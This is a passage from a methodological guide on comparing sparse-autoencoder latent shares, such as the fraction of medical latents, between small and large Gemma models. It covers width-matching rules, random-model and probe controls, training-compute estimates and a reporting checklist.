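$$\frac{M_l}{M_s} = \left(\frac{S_s}{S_l}\right)^{1/b} = \left(\frac{1.06}{0.90}\right)^{1/0.21} \approx 2.2$$

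A width rule will therefore show a rise if it makes the 27B dictionary more than about 2.2 times as wide as the 270M one, and a fall if it makes it less. An equal expansion factor makes it 8.4 times as wide, so it will show a rise.

L0 matters less here. Tripling it from 50 to 150 at a width of 65K lowers the share by 8% in the 270M model and 6% in the 27B model. Scaling L0 with hidden size would pair an L0 of 10 in the 270M model with 84 in the 27B model. This gives a ratio of about 0.7, so the share also falls at equal width under that rule.

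### Repeating the comparison under the second rule

A 262K dictionary on the 27B model has an expansion factor of 48.8. The 270M model would need 31,208 latents to match it, which is 46% of the way from 16K to 65K on a logarithmic scale. Interpolating gives a share of 0.91%, compared with 1.20% for the 27B model, so the ratio is 1.32. Repeating this at every depth gives:

| Depth | 27B share divided by 270M share, equal width | 27B share divided by 270M share, equal expansion |
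|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.97 | 1.42 |
| 50% | 0.85 | 1.32 |
| 65% | 0.83 | 1.27 |
| 85% | 1.04 | 1.55 |

Suppose the share has a standard deviation of 4% across seeds in the repeat runs. The ratio of two shares then has a standard deviation of about 5.7%, so a difference below about 11% could easily be chance. At equal width, the share falls at the two middle depths and shows no clear change at the other two. At equal expansion, it rises at all four depths.

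The claim fails the test the researcher set in advance. The researcher would report: "At equal width, the medical share is 15% to 17% lower in the 27B model at the two middle depths and doesn't clearly differ elsewhere. At equal expansion factor, it is 27% to 55% higher. At the halfway depth, the direction of the difference changes when the 27B dictionary is about 2.2 times as wide." Reporting only the second column would turn this into a finding that medicine takes up more of the larger model. Averaging the columns would be no better, because the average doesn't correspond to any pair of dictionaries.

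Different results would have allowed a firmer conclusion. If the 27B share at the halfway depth had been 1.70% at a width of 65K, with the same slope, the difference would vanish only if the 27B model's dictionary were about ten times narrower than the 270M model's, which none of the usual matching rules would produce. If the slopes had been close to zero, the two rules would have led to the same conclusion.

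This measurement is least reliable for the narrowest dictionaries. A share of 0.80% at a width of 16K is about 131 latents, so chance variation of 11 latents would change the share by about 8% of its value.

### A control with random models

Even a result that holds under both rules might not come from anything the models learned. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, tested this by training SAEs on randomised Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. In their main randomised versions, they replaced each weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. One version kept the trained token vectors, and another randomised those too.

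A language model wrote a description of each sampled latent and then used it to judge which marked tokens had activated the latent. Scores rose with model size for both trained and random models, and the two were often similar, especially at the larger sizes. Since the random models had learned nothing, a researcher who tested only trained models could have mistaken the rise for an effect of learning at scale.

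Dictionary width may explain the trend. Heap and colleagues used an expansion factor of 64 for every model, so width rose from 32,768 latents for the smallest model to 262,144 for the largest. They speculate that latents in larger SAEs are easier to describe because they are more specific. Changing the expansion factor and $k$ on Pythia-160M didn't affect their main conclusion.

A simpler measurement, how widely each latent's activation was spread over different tokens, did separate trained models from random ones. The spread increased in later layers of the trained models but not in those of the random models, whose latents tended to respond to one or a few tokens. So SAEs may still find something the model learned, but the study shows that a good average score for descriptions isn't evidence that they have.

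For the medical comparison, the most useful random model keeps the trained token vectors. Its dictionary may still have a latent for "insulin", because the word has a consistent vector, but it should have few latents for ideas that many different words can express. Suppose the medical share at equal width falls from 0.30% in the random 270M model to 0.25% in the random 27B model. The share in the trained models falls by about the same proportion, so hidden size and vocabulary could explain that fall without any difference in what the models learned. If the share doesn't change between the random models, this explanation becomes much less likely.

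Gemma Scope 2 covers only trained models, so the researcher would have to train the dictionaries for this control. They should also train new dictionaries on the trained models with the same recipe, since using the published ones would add a difference in training recipe to the comparison.

A control that needs less compute keeps the subject models unchanged and randomises part of the SAE. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* includes a version that fixes a random encoder and learns only the thresholds and decoder. The medical share depends only on when latents fire, so a rough version of this control needs no training. The researcher draws 65,536 random directions in each model's activation space, sets the thresholds so that an average of 50 are active per token, and counts the medical ones. If their share changes between the models as much as the trained SAEs' share does, the learned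 dictionaries add little evidence.

### A control that needs no dictionary

Probes can help explain a fall in the medical share. Suppose the researcher lists 200 medical concepts, such as "kidney disease" and "antibiotics", and trains a linear probe for each concept on each model's activations. If the probes detect 148 concepts in the 270M model and 191 in the 27B model, the larger model represents more of the listed concepts, even though the medical share of its latents is lower at equal width. This can happen if the number of concepts represented increases proportionally more in other subjects than in medicine.

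Probes don't measure a share, so we can't use them to choose between the two matching rules. But we can use them to check for concepts that a dictionary has missed, since a dictionary can miss concepts even when it has enough latents. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* trained SAEs with 3,200 latents on artificial data with 3,200 known features, some much more common than others. The SAEs explained about 71% of the variance, but three of the four designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, almost all of them common ones, while the fourth, TopK, recovered 43%.

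A probe on the 27B model has 5,376 weights, compared with 640 on the 270M model, so it can fit meaningless patterns in a much larger set of examples. The researcher should use the same examples for both models, with many more than 5,376 for training, and score the probes on held-out passages. Retraining the probes with shuffled labels shows how well they score when the labels are unrelated to the passages.

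It is also worth repeating the latent count for other subjects, such as law and sport. If their shares change by about the same factor as the medical share, the difference isn't specific to medicine.

### When only one width exists

Some models have dictionaries of only one published width. The first Gemma Scope, for example, has only 131K dictionaries for Gemma 2 27B. A researcher can't measure a slope from one width, but can still calculate how steep it would have to be to matter.

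Suppose the medical share is 20% higher in a large model than in a small one at equal width. The slope for single-token latents in GPT-2 was about 0.3. If the medical slope were the same, making the small model's dictionary 1.8 times as wide would remove the difference. Dictionaries of several widths for the small model, if available, would give a better estimate of the slope, although it may not apply to the large model.

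Deleting latents at random from a wide dictionary doesn't imitate a narrow one, because the expected share stays the same. Keeping only the most common latents is closer, since narrow SAEs tend to find common features first, but the wide dictionary may have split some of those features. In a Matryoshka SAE, the first part of the dictionary can stand in for a narrower one. The researcher should measure its L0 separately, because it will be lower than the full dictionary's.

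If none of this is possible, the conclusion should name the dictionaries, as in "the share is higher in the larger model with these two 131K dictionaries".

### When training new SAEs is worth the cost

An SAE has about $2dM$ weights. Training takes roughly six arithmetic operations per weight per token, and running the first half of a subject model with $N$ parameters takes about $N$ operations per token. For $T$ training tokens, the total is

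$$C \approx T\,(12dM + N)$$

*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* reports that training each SAE on 500 million tokens took about 12 hours on one A100 GPU. The SAEs had 73,728 latents for Gemma 2 2B and 131,072 for Llama 3 8B. The processing speeds calculated from these two cases with the formula differ by a factor of three, so the table gives ranges. Each estimate is for training one SAE, placed halfway through the model's layers, on 500 million tokens.

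| Width | Weights, 270M | A100-hours, 270M | Weights, 27B | A100-hours, 27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16K | 21 million | 0.3–1 | 176 million | 23–73 |
| 65K | 84 million | 0.6–2 | 705 million | 26–81 |
| 262K | 336 million | 2–6 | 2.8 billion | 36–114 |
| 1M | 1.3 billion | 7–22 | 11.3 billion | 78–245 |

At a width of 16K, running the 27B model accounts for about 96% of the compute. Training the three narrower SAEs on the same activations would therefore take about half as much compute as training them separately. The widest SAEs would need several processors, because the 27B model alone fills most of an A100's memory. Matching the 4 billion tokens that the first Gemma Scope used for its 16K SAEs would take eight times as much compute.

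If a comparison needs a dictionary that the suite lacks, it is usually best to train one for the small model. A 31,208-latent dictionary for the 270M model would replace the interpolation in the equal-expansion comparison and take about an hour to train. Its training recipe would differ from Google's, so the researcher should first train a dictionary at a width the suite already has and compare its medical share with the published dictionary's. If the shares don't match, the researcher should train new SAEs for both models.

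Gemma Scope 2 already covers the 27B model, so there is little reason to train another full grid of SAEs on it. Training is worthwhile for the random-model control, or for extra seeds when a claim depends on a small difference. Heap and colleagues trained most of their SAEs on 100 million tokens. At that budget, a 65K dictionary for a random 27B model would take roughly 5 to 16 A100-hours.

### Reporting checklist

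A report of the comparison should include:

- the claim, the formula for the quantity, and the test for deciding which latents count
- the primary rule, the second rule and the criterion for a rise, with a note of any that changed after the researcher saw results
- the exact subject models, including whether they are base or instruct versions, and the layer and relative depth of each site
- the source of each dictionary, its design, width, expansion factor, measured L0 and number of training tokens
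- the number of live latents, the definition of "live", and the amount and kind of text used for the count
- content FVU and delta loss for each dictionary
- the full grid of results, including settings that don't support the conclusion
- the slope on width and L0 within each model, and the width ratio at which the difference vanishes
- the number of seeds and the variation between them
- the results of the random-model and probe controls, or a statement that the researcher didn't run them
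- the verdict under each rule, with the rule in the same sentence as the result

A comparison should report delta loss both in nats and as a score. For one Gemma 2 2B dictionary, Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* lists a loss of 3.05 with the SAE and 2.94 without it. This is a rise of 0.11 nats, but the corresponding score is 0.99.

### Warning signs

| Warning sign | Likely cause | What to do |
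|---|---|---|
| The difference changes direction between equal width and equal expansion | The quantity depends strongly on width | Report both results and the width ratio at which they cross |
| The difference appears at only one L0 | L0 is too low for one model, so its latents mix features | Repeat at higher L0s and check probing scores |
| The slope on width differs greatly between models | One model's wide SAEs are undertrained, or its narrow ones already cover the subject | Compare the error at half the training budget and at the end |
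| One dictionary has many more dead latents | The training recipe suited one model better | Use live counts, and retrain if the gap is large |
| The share changes when the definition of "live" changes | The text is too short to measure rare latents | Use more text |
| Two seeds differ as much as the two models | Random variation | Add seeds, or report no detectable difference |
| Random models show the same trend | Width, hidden size or vocabulary produces it | Don't attribute the trend to learning |
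| Probes find a concept that the dictionary lacks | The dictionary is too narrow, or specific latents have absorbed the concept | Try a wider dictionary and groups of latents |
| Total FVU matches but content FVU doesn't | A few very large activations dominate the error | Match or report content FVU |
| A trend jumps at one model size | The suite, model version or training budget changes there | Leave that size out and see whether the trend remains |
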